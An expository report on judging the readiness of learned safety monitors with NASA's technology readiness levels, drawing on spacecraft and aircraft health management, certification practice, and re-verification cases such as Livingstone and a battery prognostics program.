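# Maturity assessment for learned safety monitors and classifiers

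## Learned monitors and the nine technology readiness levels

A learned safety monitor is a component trained on data to watch another system and signal when that system's state, input or output looks unsafe. One such monitor watches a spacecraft's gyroscopes, which measure how fast the craft is turning. Engineers train it on telemetry, the sensor readings a spacecraft radios to the ground, from periods when the gyroscopes worked well. The monitor learns the normal pattern and raises an alarm when new readings depart from it. Another monitor screens requests to a chatbot using a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Developers train the classifier on examples of dangerous and harmless requests. It then flags dangerous ones, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, before the chatbot answers.

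The gyroscopes and the chatbot are the monitored systems. A monitor's signal has no effect on its own, so engineers connect it to an action, such as a warning on a flight controller's screen, a switch to a spare gyroscope, or a refusal in place of the chatbot's answer. The monitor and the action together form a safety layer. Aerospace engineers use the term "health management" for detecting, diagnosing and predicting faults from a machine's sensor data. Much of this work involves no learning. A model-based component does the same job using an explicit description of the machine, such as an engineer's equations for how a gyroscope should respond when the thrusters fire.

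Most learned monitors produce a score, and engineers choose a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags at that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. Suppose the chatbot's classifier flags 90 of 100 dangerous requests and 50 of 10,000 harmless ones. Its detection rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 0.5%. If the developers lower the threshold, the same classifier might catch 96 of the dangerous requests and block 300 of the harmless ones, so a detection rate is of little use without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are unsafe.

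### The cost of misjudging a monitor

Someone has to judge whether a monitor is ready before anyone relies on it. Engineers make this judgment about every new component, but a mistake about a monitor tends to have worse consequences, for two reasons.

When a monitor misses a fault, the controller's screen looks the same as it does when nothing is wrong. A weak monitor can therefore stay in service for a long time before anyone notices, unlike a failed pump, which stops the flow.

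The larger problem is that people change what they do because the monitor exists. Suppose a team reviews gyroscope data by hand every week and catches 80 of every 100 developing faults. It then installs a monitor whose developers claim a 95% detection rate, and drops the weekly review to save labour. If the true rate is 60%, the team now misses 40 faults in every 100 instead of 20, and the spacecraft is worse off than it was without the monitor. Unlike a bad battery, which only fails to supply power, a bad monitor can also lead a project to give up the precaution it replaced. Something similar happens with the chatbot if its developer trusts the classifier and releases a more capable model than it otherwise would have.

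This argument holds only to the extent that people relax other precautions. A team that adds a weak monitor and keeps everything else in place loses mainly the time it spends on false alarms. Too much caution also does harm, because a good monitor can't catch anything if it isn't used.

### Where the scale came from

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) form a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to proven operation. In *Technology Readiness Levels*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reports that experts agree TRLs are the most common measure for communicating how ready a technology is.

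The scale came from NASA, but accounts differ on when. ECSS, through which European space agencies and companies write common standards, dates the method to the 1970s in its *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017), when NASA wanted a way to choose among many candidate technologies for its spaceflight programmes. *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to NASA's systems engineering handbook, and the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* both date the first description of the levels to the 1980s, and the latter adds that the first version had seven levels. The earlier date may refer to the idea and the later one to its publication. Beauchamp and Frerking (2023) compiled a history at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide*, and the earliest document in it is a 1988 conference paper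 by Stanley Sadin, Frederick Povinelli and Robert Rosen. In 1995 John Mankins of NASA set out nine levels in a white paper, and the US defence and energy departments and the European Space Agency issued their own guidance over the following decade or so.

In 2013 the International Organization for Standardization published a common version of the scale, ISO 16290. As ECSS reads it, the standard adds a new level 5 for tests on reduced-scale hardware, moves Mankins's levels 5 and 6 up to 6 and 7, and drops his level 7, a prototype demonstration in space. A European component at level 7 may therefore have been tested no further than an American one at level 6.

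NASA's internal assessments were also inconsistent, which mattered because the agency expects new technology to have reached TRL 6 by a project's preliminary design review. Beauchamp and Frerking recount that technologists overestimated readiness, flight projects were too averse to risk, and assessments varied between NASA centres. GAO criticised the agency for identifying and assessing critical technologies subjectively. In response, NASA commissioned an agency-wide guide, SP-20205003605, which Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) wrote.

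### The nine levels

Each level has an exit criterion, the evidence required before a technology gets credit for the level. The table below paraphrases the software descriptions and exit criteria in *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a page from NASA's Earth Science Technology Office.

| TRL | Stage | State of the software | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Research establishes the mathematics and the architectural properties that the software would rest on | A peer-reviewed publication of that research |
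| 2 | Concept | A use is in view but remains speculative; developers define the algorithms, code the basic principles and experiment on synthetic data | A written description of the concept that covers feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Separate pieces of code with limited functions test the critical properties | Documented analysis or experiments that confirm the predicted values of key parameters |
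| 4 | Laboratory test of components | The critical pieces run together; the team defines the relevant environment and predicts performance there | Documented results that match the predictions, and a written definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | Component test in a relevant environment | The software runs from end to end, connected to systems or simulations like the intended ones, and performs as predicted; the team predicts performance in operation | Documented results that match the predictions, and a written account of what scaling up requires |
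| 6 | Prototype in a relevant environment | A prototype handles realistic problems at full scale, with partial integration into existing systems | Documented results that match the predictions |
| 7 | Prototype in the operational environment | A prototype with all key functions works alongside the operational hardware and software; most bugs are gone | Documented results that match the predictions |
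| 8 | Finished system, qualified | The debugged and fully integrated software succeeds in simulated operational scenarios; manuals, verification and validation are complete | Documented results that verify the predictions |
| 9 | Proven in use | The software has operated successfully in its real environment, and a team stands ready to maintain it | Documented results from the mission |

NASA's heading for level 6 uses "operational environment", but the hardware description beside it and Beauchamp and Frerking's slides use "relevant environment". The table above follows the slides because level 7 already covers the operational environment.

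The exit criterion is nearly the same from level 3 to level 8. The team predicts how the technology will perform, tests it, and shows that the results agree with the prediction. For a heat shield, the prediction comes from physics, and Beauchamp and Frerking accordingly ask for analysis that starts from physical principles and equations. Nobody has such equations for the share of dangerous requests that a classifier will catch. Its developers can measure the detection rate on one set of examples and predict that it will hold on another, but this prediction is weaker because it does not include the conditions under which it should fail. The table also has no entry for training data. Its wording dates back to at least 2008, when the National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* reprinted it from a draft of NASA's procedural requirements.

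NASA's documents also differ in how they treat the software column. *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's requirements for systems engineering, includes software descriptions in its definitions of the levels. But Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues state in the best-practice guide that it does not address the maturity of software itself. Beauchamp and Frerking, who both worked on the guide, explain that software TRLs were not standard in the software community and that the guideline no longer includes them. An engineer assessing a learned monitor can therefore use NASA's official software definitions, but the official assessment method does not cover software.

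ECSS notes that the ISO definitions do not cover software and that even Europe has no uniform practice. It offers its own mapping: a prototype of the main functions at level 3, an alpha version at level 4, a beta version at level 5, and a product release at level 6. At level 5, ECSS also asks developers for a formal definition of the domain in which the software may be used, which NASA's column lacks, and for tests against the requirements of that whole domain. This is valuable for a learned monitor because its developers would have to write down which gyroscopes, or which languages and kinds of request, the monitor is meant to handle.

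### Relevant environment

The middle levels of the scale depend on the term "relevant environment". NASA defines three environments in NPR 7123.1D. A laboratory environment does not account for the conditions of real use at all, and tests there show only that the underlying principle works. The operational environment is where the final product will run. The relevant environment is the part of the operational environment that a test must reproduce to stress the new and risky aspects of the technology, so a test needs to include only the conditions that could plausibly make the technology fail.

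NASA's own worked example is terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander finds its position by comparing camera images of the ground with maps made from orbit. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, engineers reached level 4 in 2007 by running the algorithms on images recorded earlier, during a sounding rocket flight that imitated a Mars landing. In 2013, at level 5, the system ran in real time on prototype hardware in the laboratory. It reached level 6 in 2015, when engineers flew the prototype on a helicopter over many kinds of terrain. A helicopter over Arizona or California differs from a lander over Mars, but the flights tested the part of a landing most likely to defeat the method, which is producing immediate answers from a moving camera over varied ground. Later that year the system steered a rocket through two pinpoint landings on Earth (level 7), and in 2021 it guided the Mars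 2020 rover during its descent (level 9).

For learned monitors, the hard part is deciding what belongs in the subset. NASA's definition of the operational environment for software refers to the platform on which the software runs, and ECSS's software table likewise requires tests on the real processor. Hardware matters, but a learned monitor is more likely to fail because of the data it receives. A relevant environment for the gyroscope monitor would include readings taken during manoeuvres, temperature swings and the slow ageing of the instruments. For the classifier, it would include slang, long conversations, many languages and users who disguise what they want. Engineers call a difference between the data in use and the data in training or testing distribution shift. A test that contains none of the likely shifts is closer to a laboratory test, whatever hardware it ran on. NASA comes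 closest to addressing this in its level 6 requirement for "full-scale realistic problems", but the assessor must decide what counts as realistic.

NASA acknowledges in its handbook appendix that what is relevant to one application may be irrelevant to another. It advises settling the definitions before anyone assigns a readiness level and using an experienced team for the remaining judgement calls.

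### Verification and validation

Verification proves that a product meets its stated requirements, while validation proves that it does what its users need in the way they intend to use it. In NPR 7123.1D, NASA phrases verification as the question "Did I build the product right" and validation as "Am I building the right product".

A monitor can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose a gyroscope monitor is required to flag 95% of the faults in an archive of past missions with at most one false alarm a month. Engineers verify it by running it on the archive and confirming that it meets both figures. In operation, the alarm may then arrive only ten minutes before a gyroscope fails, while the controllers need an hour to switch to a spare. The requirement didn't specify a warning time, so verification could not have exposed the problem.

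NASA also validates the requirements themselves, which must be clear, complete, consistent and individually verifiable. The chatbot classifier's central requirement, to flag dangerous requests, is not clear enough, because two careful people can disagree over whether a question about pesticide chemistry is dangerous. Until the developers settle such cases in a written policy, they have nothing definite to verify the classifier against.

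The names of the levels blur the distinction between verification and validation. NASA's level 4 is "validation" in a laboratory environment, but by NASA's definition a laboratory test does not account for the conditions of use, so it can hardly show that users will get what they need. The ISO standard uses the better word, "verification", in the names of levels 4 and 5.

### What a level leaves out

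According to NASA, a TRL basically describes a technology's performance history, meaning what people have demonstrated and under what conditions. Readers often take it to mean more.

A TRL does not indicate how good a technology is. The exit criteria require results that match predictions, so a monitor that catches 60% of faults, as its developers predicted, satisfies them as well as one that catches 99%. The standard of performance has to come from the project's requirements, and "TRL 7" without them is close to meaningless for a monitor. Beauchamp and Frerking stress that a TRL always belongs to a set of requirements, and they note that the best-practice guide does not define those requirements.

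A system takes the level of its least mature element, so a high level for the monitor does not carry over to the safety layer. Beauchamp and Frerking allow at most level 5 for a component tested only in isolation. To claim level 6 for the safety layer, a team must either test the whole layer or show by analysis that every connection is routine engineering and that no new behaviour emerges when the parts work together. Showing this by analysis looks hard for any monitor whose alarms go to people, because behaviour such as a tired controller's response to the fourth alarm of the night emerges only in the assembled system.

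The scale also doesn't measure cost or difficulty. ECSS warns that the effort needed to move up a level depends on the technology and cannot be projected linearly. Terrain-relative navigation, for example, took fifteen years to go from level 1 to level 2 but reached levels 6 and 7 in the same year. NASA therefore recommends a separate Advancement Degree of Difficulty Assessment to estimate what the remaining steps will require.

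A technology readiness level (TRL) doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do. European engineers sort software into criticality categories by the consequences of failure, and ECSS treats the category as independent of the TRL. A monitor that protects a camera and one that protects a crew could both be at TRL 8, though the second should have to meet a far stricter standard of evidence. ECSS does connect the two when a team wants to put an existing software component to a more critical use than the one it qualified for. The team must re-engineer the component first.

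A technology's readiness level does not carry over to a new use. When a proven system goes into a different design and a different environment, NASA lowers it to TRL 5, at least at first, and ECSS allows for a drop from 9 to 4. The gyroscope monitor might work well for years on one spacecraft and still start again near the middle of the scale on another with different gyroscopes, because it learned normal behavior from the first spacecraft's telemetry. If analysis then shows that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones, NASA permits a rating of 6 or 7.

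## Readiness levels in spacecraft and aircraft health monitoring

Engineers have tried for decades to bring health-management software into routine use on spacecraft and aircraft. According to *State-of-the-art in integrated vehicle health management*, by Benedettini, Baines and colleagues, a 1992 NASA report named it the agency's highest-priority technology for space transportation. The review, which mostly covers work published between 2000 and 2008, found that applications were still limited. By then, several programs had worked in demonstrations, some in space, and their developers could claim level 6 or 7 on NASA's readiness scale, but many of the people who ran missions still did not want to depend on the programs.

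### What the software does

A health-monitoring system only has to collect data about a vehicle's condition. Benedettini and colleagues reserve the term "health management" for systems whose designers also specify what people or machines will do with the data.

Malin and Oliver (2007), in *Making Technology Ready*, a study for NASA, divide health management into six functions. For example, in a spacecraft with two cooling pumps, one of which has a worn bearing, fault detection means noticing that the worn pump draws too much current. Diagnosis traces this symptom to its root cause, ideally down to the smallest part the crew can replace, so the software has to distinguish a worn bearing from a blocked filter or a faulty current sensor. Prognosis estimates how likely the pump is to fail, and when. Situational awareness combines the results from every subsystem into a summary that a controller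 can take in at a glance. Impact assessment works out what the fault means for the mission. Here, the spacecraft can no longer count on its spare pump, and the "next worst thing" that could happen is a failure of the good one. Recommendation ranks the possible responses, such as resting the worn pump until the crew can change the bearing.

Some of these functions are harder to test than others. Engineers can score detection by counting hits and misses on cases whose true state they know. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), explains that diagnosis is harder to score. The software has to choose among many possible faults, and it often returns a list of suspects instead of one. To score a prognosis, engineers need to know when the part failed, so most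 of the available measures work only in retrospect.

Malin and Oliver add that developers had concentrated on detection and diagnosis and neglected impact assessment. A single readiness level for a whole health-management program can hide such gaps, because the least mature element sets the level. A program with proven detection and untried prognosis gets only the level of its prognosis.

### Two decades of research and few critical uses

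*Technology Maturation of Integrated System Health Management* (Feather, Uckun and Hicks, 2008) reports that mission-critical uses of health management in aerospace were "few and far between" after two decades of significant investment. It attributes this partly to the ordinary risks of new technology, which can fail technically, arrive late or cost too much. It adds that health management may need new ways of operating a vehicle to be useful, and that these are also unproven.

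In the pump example, a good prognosis saves money only if the maintenance team stops replacing pumps on a fixed schedule and waits for the software's warning. Writing separately at NASA's Ames Research Center, Serdar Uckun described the safety strategies that engineers traditionally considered prudent: duplicate hardware and frequent inspection, overhaul and replacement. A project that keeps all these precautions gets little back for the cost of the monitor, but dropping them means giving up methods with a long record and relying on a monitor with hardly any.

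Feather and colleagues called laboratory and flight demonstrations necessary but insufficient, and argued that a new technology also needs a solid business case before an operator considers it for a whole fleet. They then used an assessment process from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to find the technologies and development activities that would remove the most risk per dollar. Without an expected saving, nobody will pay for the testing that comes after a demonstration, although the business case itself doesn't make a monitor more accurate.

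### The interviews at NASA

Malin and Oliver interviewed twelve representatives of groups within NASA to learn what worried the people who would have to use the software. The interviewees came from safety, engineering and the programme offices of the Space Shuttle, the International Space Station and Constellation (then NASA's programme for returning astronauts to the Moon), and included flight controllers and an astronaut. Malin and Oliver also reviewed the literature, and reported a general impression among NASA engineers that health-management technologies were "too risky".

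Much of the worry was about complexity. Operations staff had also become sceptical of demonstrations, mostly for reasons unrelated to the algorithms. Some technologists could not show how anyone would keep the program working during a mission. Others had built their program from old information about the vehicle, sometimes because they could get nothing better, which made a capable program look bad. Malin and Oliver advise developers to demonstrate with current data and to include the procedure operators would use to update the program when the vehicle changes.

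Twelve interviews can't establish what NASA as a whole thought, and Malin and Oliver don't report how many of the twelve held each view. They write mainly about model-based software, and some of its problems, such as the effort of building and maintaining a description of the vehicle, matter less for a learned monitor. The complaint about old information applies directly, since a monitor trained on telemetry from before a pump was redesigned has the same defect.

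Interviewees repeatedly asked for an intermediate development phase after a technology had reached TRL 6 or 7, in which engineers would redevelop it using the procedures for writing, testing and certifying critical flight software. Prototypes seldom meet those standards. For example, before Livingstone 2, a NASA diagnostic program, could take part in its flight experiments, engineers had to move it to another operating system, convert it to C++ and remove programming techniques that make memory use hard to predict.

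NASA's scale arguably already covers this work, because level 8 requires finished software with complete verification and validation. But the level numbers don't measure how much of the prototype the engineers may have to replace. If they rewrite the code, the tests that earned level 7 are still good evidence for the method but much weaker evidence for the program that will fly. A manager who takes "TRL 7" to mean nearly finished will budget too little time and money.

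Malin and Oliver also hold that health-management technology must be more reliable than the systems it manages. This standard is demanding for the monitor of a pump that rarely fails, but if the monitor fails more often than the pump, many of its alarms will be caused by its own faults.

### Difficulty and programme readiness

Malin and Oliver discuss two measures that cover what a TRL leaves out, one for the remaining engineering and one for the organisation that would use the technology.

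NASA recommends assessing Advancement Degree of Difficulty (AD2) alongside a TRL. Mankins (1998), in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty*, had already proposed a companion to the readiness scale for grading how hard a technology would be to mature. AD2, which Malin and Oliver take from a 2006 white paper by J. W. Bilbro, divides this difficulty into four areas: design and analysis, implementation, operations, and test and evaluation.

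Their recommendations give a fair idea of what each area would ask of the pump monitor:

- In design, the people who build the pump and the people who write the software have to agree on how many sensors to install, of what type and where. Ideally every critical fault would produce a pattern of readings that no other fault produces.
- In implementation, the software has to run fast enough within the memory and processing power of a flight computer.
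- For testing, the team needs a facility that can imitate processor failures, wrong sensor readings and faults that set off other faults. Malin and Oliver list the lack of suitable facilities as a risk in its own right.
- In operations, somebody has to update the monitor when the pump's configuration changes, and to check the updated version.

A team with an excellent algorithm could do badly on all four. Malin and Oliver want sponsors to make the assessment before a mission project formally begins. That seems right for monitors in particular, because the answers affect the hardware. If the pump leaves the factory without a vibration sensor, later software improvements can't supply the missing readings.

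Program Readiness for Transition (PRT) measures the customer's readiness. Malin and Oliver, citing a 2003 conference paper by W. L. Nolte and colleagues, list three elements: the customer's commitment, the technology's place in the programme's systems engineering, and its place in the planning documents. For the pump monitor, this means that the office responsible for cooling has agreed to use it, the spacecraft's designers have reserved computing time and telemetry capacity for it, and the schedule and budget include its tests. The Space Shuttle would have scored poorly because its architecture was so inflexible that adding health-management technology was prohibitively expensive, however good the algorithm.

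MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a guide for teams that develop defence technology, makes the much broader claim that the barriers to putting technology into use are typically programmatic and organisational, not technical. This may be true of defence technology in general, but it is doubtful for learned monitors, because proving that a monitor detects rare faults is a hard technical problem. PRT also does not measure whether a monitor works, and a programme can be fully committed to a bad monitor.

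### A roadmap from simulation to service

*Simulation Framework and Certification Guidance for Condition Monitoring and Prognostic Health Management* (2012), by Buderath and Adhikari of the aerospace company Cassidian, describes in more detail how a team might collect evidence as a health-management system matures. Its roadmap orders test platforms by rising TRL, from software models to aircraft in service.

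The team first uses the tools of reliability-centred maintenance, a method for deciding which failures matter and which maintenance tasks would control them. It then tests the monitor on a component simulation, which models a single part such as a hydraulic actuator, and on a component rig, a test bench that runs the real part. If the cost and stakes justify it, the team also uses formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving properties of a design.

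An integrated simulation of the whole aircraft comes next. Cassidian's version runs on PCs and models the aerodynamics, hydraulics, landing gear, fuel system and structure. It calculates what each sensor would read, adds noise and errors, and passes the readings to the monitor. Test engineers insert faults from a control screen. According to Buderath and Adhikari, inserting several faults under fixed conditions is enough to develop diagnostic functions. Prognosis also requires a model of how each type of damage grows.

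The engineers then check both functions with Monte Carlo simulations, which are large numbers of runs with randomly chosen faults. These include "soft" faults, which affect the readings before the part fails, and "hard" faults, which give no measurable sign beforehand. Because hard faults can't be predicted from the readings, the mix of the two strongly affects how well the monitor seems to perform, and an assessor should ask how the engineers chose the mix.

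Simulation is inherently limited because the engineers decide what a fault looks like. Buderath and Adhikari concede that their framework doesn't completely deal with defects created by the designer, and say that the simulator itself needs qualification. The problem is worse for a learned monitor. If developers train and test it on faults from the same simulator, a high detection rate may only mean that the monitor has learned patterns specific to that simulator.

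Replayed flight data removes part of this problem. The engineers switch off the physics calculations and feed sensor readings from real flights into the monitor. These readings may come from a similar subsystem on another type of aircraft. The noise and manoeuvres are real, but most flights have no faults, so the recordings are more useful for finding false alarms than missed faults.

After replay, an integration rig connects the simulation to physical test equipment. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, real aircraft subsystems run against a simulated flight and simulated harsh conditions, and engineers can again inject faults. Buderath and Adhikari expect this to shorten later trials on aircraft, but they warn that it requires a huge investment. They say the decision to use it should depend on an analysis of cost and impact.

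The team deploys the system only at this point, starting with ground equipment and non-critical airborne functions. Buderath and Adhikari think a simulation of high enough fidelity justifies installing it for those airborne functions. They were describing their own company's product, so other engineers might want more evidence.

In the next phase, controlled service, the monitor runs on working aircraft, but maintenance staff treat its output as advice and compare it with the instructions of the conventional programme. Engineers use the new data to calibrate the sensors and to tune and train the algorithms. Once the algorithms have matured, this phase also includes deployment for critical functions. After certification, the monitor can receive maintenance credit, which is official permission for it to replace a scheduled task. The operator continues to validate the monitor in service.

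Controlled service is a reasonable answer to the dilemma of the two cooling pumps. The operator keeps the old precautions while the monitor builds up a record, and pays for both in the meantime. However, the tuning means that the version that finally receives the credit is no longer the one that passed the earlier tests.

### Fitness for flight and fitness for purpose

Buderath and Adhikari distinguish between a system being fit for flight and being fit for purpose. A system is fit for flight if an aircraft can safely carry it, which in practice means that it withstands the conditions on board and does not disturb other equipment. It is fit for purpose if it detects the faults it is meant to detect. A small number of test flights can prove that a system is fit for flight, but not that it is fit for purpose. In their example of structural damage, cracks are so infrequent that collecting enough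 evidence of detection in operation might take years of flight tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that a certain type of crack appears once in 100,000 flight hours. A 100-hour test campaign then has about one chance in a thousand of encountering one. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would average 1.5 such cracks a year, so engineers would wait more than thirteen years for twenty chances to see whether the monitor works.

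Every flight of a healthy aircraft could produce a false alarm, so false alarms show up much sooner than missed faults. After a year in service, the engineers may know the false-positive rate quite well but still know very little about the detection rate, so a year without alarms is weak evidence that the monitor works.

According to Meissner and colleagues, one of the central difficulties of validation is that a team has to demonstrate a detection rate without deliberately putting real faults into a safety-critical system such as an aircraft. Another is that a team may want to lengthen the interval between inspections without first waiting as long as the new interval.

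Engineers usually damage specimens in a laboratory, as a substitute for damaged aircraft, and extrapolate the results to the aircraft. Buderath and Adhikari cite a proposal to do this through generalisation and calibration, and they expect the details to differ between monitoring techniques. The reliability of the extrapolation depends on how closely the specimen resembles the aircraft. Meissner and colleagues observe that engineers typically assume a model that predicts the available experiments will also hold in its intended use beyond those experiments. The physics of crack growth can support this assumption for a model-based component, but developers of a learned monitor have to justify it some other way or test on damage closer to what occurs on the aircraft.

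### Certification since 2012

When Buderath and Adhikari wrote, no authority had certified a health-management system for a whole aircraft, and regulators had no comprehensive rules for doing so. Thirteen years later, Meissner and colleagues, including engineers from Airbus and Delta Air Lines, still found no conclusive framework for developing certifiable systems.

Helicopters have the best guidance on health monitoring. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both explain how to install and validate monitors on large rotorcraft, but the guidance does not cover certification for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

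There is no equivalent for large aeroplanes. A 2022 FAA circular lists the topics an applicant should address, such as data transmission, ground equipment and staff qualifications, but leaves the details to the design approval holder. The international board that sets policy for aircraft maintenance planning now lets manufacturers consider a monitor as an alternative to a scheduled task. It requires the alternative to be effective but gives no method for determining whether it is.

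The standards body SAE asks engine makers to compare the monitor with human inspectors, which sets a realistic target. Meissner and colleagues cite experiments in which inspectors found about 70% of small dents on dirty, badly lit surfaces and up to 96% of larger dents on clean, well-lit ones. A monitor can therefore replace an inspection without being perfect, but it needs a trustworthy detection rate on real damage, and SAE does not explain how to obtain one.

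For helicopters, the FAA asks for different evidence depending on how serious a failure would be. Direct evidence comes from service experience, from tests in which engineers introduce a defect and let it develop, or from trials on aircraft. Indirect evidence combines analysis and engineering judgement with some validation tests, and can include analogies with other aircraft. Buderath and Adhikari say that indirect evidence is enough for failures classed as "major", but Meissner and colleagues say that these failures need direct evidence. Both cite the same FAA circular, and the name of the next category up, "Hazardous/Severe-Major", may have caused the confusion. The difference matters to developers because direct evidence takes years to collect.

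Meissner and colleagues list individual structural monitoring projects that have won approval, covering WiFi antenna installations and two parts of the Boeing 737 (the shear fittings in the centre of the wing and the rear pressure bulkhead). The participants plan to publish their lessons, but the technical details remain undisclosed, so other developers can't use these cases as a template. Many other monitors in use either cover non-critical systems or add work to the existing maintenance schedule without replacing any of it. The airline association IATA wants operators to be able to opt out of monitoring, so manufacturers must keep a conventional schedule that is safe without it.

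Learned monitors face additional demands. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which Meissner and colleagues summarise, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. Developers also have to check that small changes in the training data do not produce a very different model, and that the model keeps working in adverse conditions. Showing coverage is likely to be the hardest of these for developers of a crack monitor, because they will have thousands of hours of data from sound structures and very little from cracked ones.

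Meissner and colleagues propose a development process, but they describe it as purely theoretical and leave the authorities to decide whether to accept it. They also found little research on how to turn a high-level requirement into performance figures for a monitor. Maintenance planners call a task effective if it reduces the risk of failure to an acceptable level. A developer who wants to replace that task with a monitor needs to know what detection rate, false-positive rate and warning time would achieve the same reduction, but there is no settled way to work this out.

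## What must be verified again when a model or its data changes

Engineers have to decide which tests to repeat whenever they tune a monitor's algorithm, rewrite its code for a new computer or connect it to different sensors. Repeating every test can take months, but if they repeat none, the project has evidence only about the old version.

### Four parts and a rule

Roychoudhury, Saxena and colleagues, in *Distilling the Verification Process for Prognostics Algorithms* (2013), divide a prognostic algorithm into parts that engineers can verify separately. Their example is ComputeRUL, a program that predicts a battery's remaining useful life, meaning the time until its condition crosses a set limit. The parts are:

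- The core algorithm is the method in outline, as a flowchart or pseudocode. ComputeRUL estimates the battery's present state from its sensor readings, simulates many possible futures, and works out how long the battery has before it crosses the limit.
- The implementation is the code, in a particular programming language on a particular computer.
- The domain-specific entities are whatever ties the method to one kind of machine. For ComputeRUL these are equations describing a battery. For a data-driven algorithm they are the features that engineers extract from the data and the structure they train on them, such as a neural network.
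- The data sources are the sensors and the electronics that turn their signals into numbers.

The core algorithm may stay the same at every maturity level. But if the implementation, the model or the data source differs from the level below, engineers verify all three again.

Engineers may need to recheck the code after a sensor changes, because they verify code against requirements, and Roychoudhury and colleagues define those requirements using the model and the data. For example, a requirement might allow a certain prediction error for a battery under constant load. If the load starts to vary, that requirement no longer covers the situation, and code that met it may fail its replacement. Verification is also limited by the quality of the requirements, and Roychoudhury and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a set of requirements complete.

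They also offer a looser principle, that whoever changes a part must verify it. This is the main practical advantage of dividing the algorithm, but it requires less than the rule for moving between levels. Their worked example does not make clear which of the two they mean.

### A battery monitor from level 1 to level 9

The example follows ComputeRUL from a flowchart to science missions on an electric drone.

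| TRL | Implementation | Model | Data | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowchart | None | None | Validation |
| 2 | Mathematics on paper | Representative equations | Synthetic data | Validation |
| 3 | C++ on an ordinary laptop | Battery of any chemistry | Simulated battery damage | Both |
| 4 | C++ on the laboratory's test computer | Lithium-ion batteries similar to the drone's | Laboratory batteries under constant load | Both |
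| 5 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Laboratory batteries under varying load | Both |
| 6 | MATLAB on computers similar to the drone's | The drone's exact battery type | Recordings from the drone's batteries in ground tests | Both |
| 7 | MATLAB on the drone's own computers | Unchanged | Live readings from simple, safe flights | Both |
| 8 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Live readings from complex flights in varied conditions | Validation |
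| 9 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Live readings from science missions | Validation |

At levels 1 and 2 there is no working code to verify, so engineers ask only whether predicting battery life this way would be useful and whether the available readings track a battery's decline. From level 3 they also check the program for numerical errors. Level 4 uses real batteries, which introduce measurement errors and differences between manufactured cells. The verification list for level 7 includes communication delays and race conditions, which are faults that appear only when two processes run in a particular order. From level 3 onward, the validation tests mostly concern how accurate the predictions are and how early they come.

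Level 6 is the riskiest step in the table because everything except the core algorithm changes at once. The engineers rewrite the program in another language, replace the battery equations and switch to recordings from the drone. If the predictions get worse, they can't easily tell which change was responsible. A more careful team would first run the new code on the old laboratory data.

Roychoudhury and colleagues' requirements for levels 5 and 8 are hard to reconcile, because only the data change in both cases. At level 5 they repeat verification and validation, as their rule requires. At levels 8 and 9 they repeat only validation, reasoning that nothing else has changed since level 7. The difference could be defended on the ground that level 5 verification checks measurement errors, which depend on the data, while level 7 verification checks code and communications. But new data can affect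 these too, since complex flights can load the processor more heavily than simple ones and race conditions depend on timing. Experience from two space missions suggests that repeating both verification and validation is safer.

### Livingstone and the engine that engineers verify once

Livingstone is a diagnostic program from NASA's Ames Research Center that engineers can use on different spacecraft by giving it different models. Its developers wrote the original in LISP and its successor, Livingstone 2, in C++. A model lists the spacecraft's components and the modes each can be in, such as "open", "closed" and "stuck closed" for a camera cover. It also records the sensor readings expected in each mode and the commands that move a component from one mode to another. The reasoning engine follows the commands and predicts the readings. When the actual readings differ, it searches for the most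 likely combination of modes that would explain them.

The original Livingstone program flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999 as part of the Remote Agent, an experiment in which software also planned and carried out the probe's activities. Malin and Oliver report that Livingstone correctly diagnosed four simulated faults. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes three of them as a camera that seemed stuck on, an electronics unit that needed restarting, and a sensor that failed while the device it measured was fine. According to SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space*, the fourth was a thruster stuck closed, and the software switched to a way of steering that did not need it.

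Livingstone 2 had a longer test on the Earth Observing 1 satellite in 2004 and 2005. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* (Hayden, Sweet and Shulman) reports success in 16 of 17 scenarios. Two of the scenarios contained no fault. In the other 15, engineers altered telemetry to simulate the model's fault modes one by one (Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*). Livingstone 2 therefore diagnosed 14 of the 15 injected faults.

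In one scenario, a sensor that should have reported the camera cover fully open kept reporting that it was not. Livingstone 2 diagnosed either a broken sensor or a cover stuck halfway. Later the satellite commanded the cover to close, and a separate sensor reported it fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so the program dropped that explanation and kept the broken sensor as its diagnosis.

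The missed fault involved a data gate on one of the cameras. In ground tests, the satellite's software switched the gate on and then off again before a reading could arrive to confirm that it was on. The program never received evidence that the gate had failed to switch on, and the team started the test expecting to miss this fault.

These results are good evidence that the program can diagnose faults that its model includes, but much weaker evidence that it can diagnose faults the modellers did not foresee. The program ran in orbit for at least 143 days, during which no component within its scope actually failed.

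Malin and Oliver conclude from this experiment that if engineers keep the engine separate from its models, they can verify the engine once and then test only the new model and its connection to the engine when the spacecraft changes. Roychoudhury and colleagues would also have them verify the implementation again. The difference matters to a project's budget because a spacecraft's configuration may change many times.

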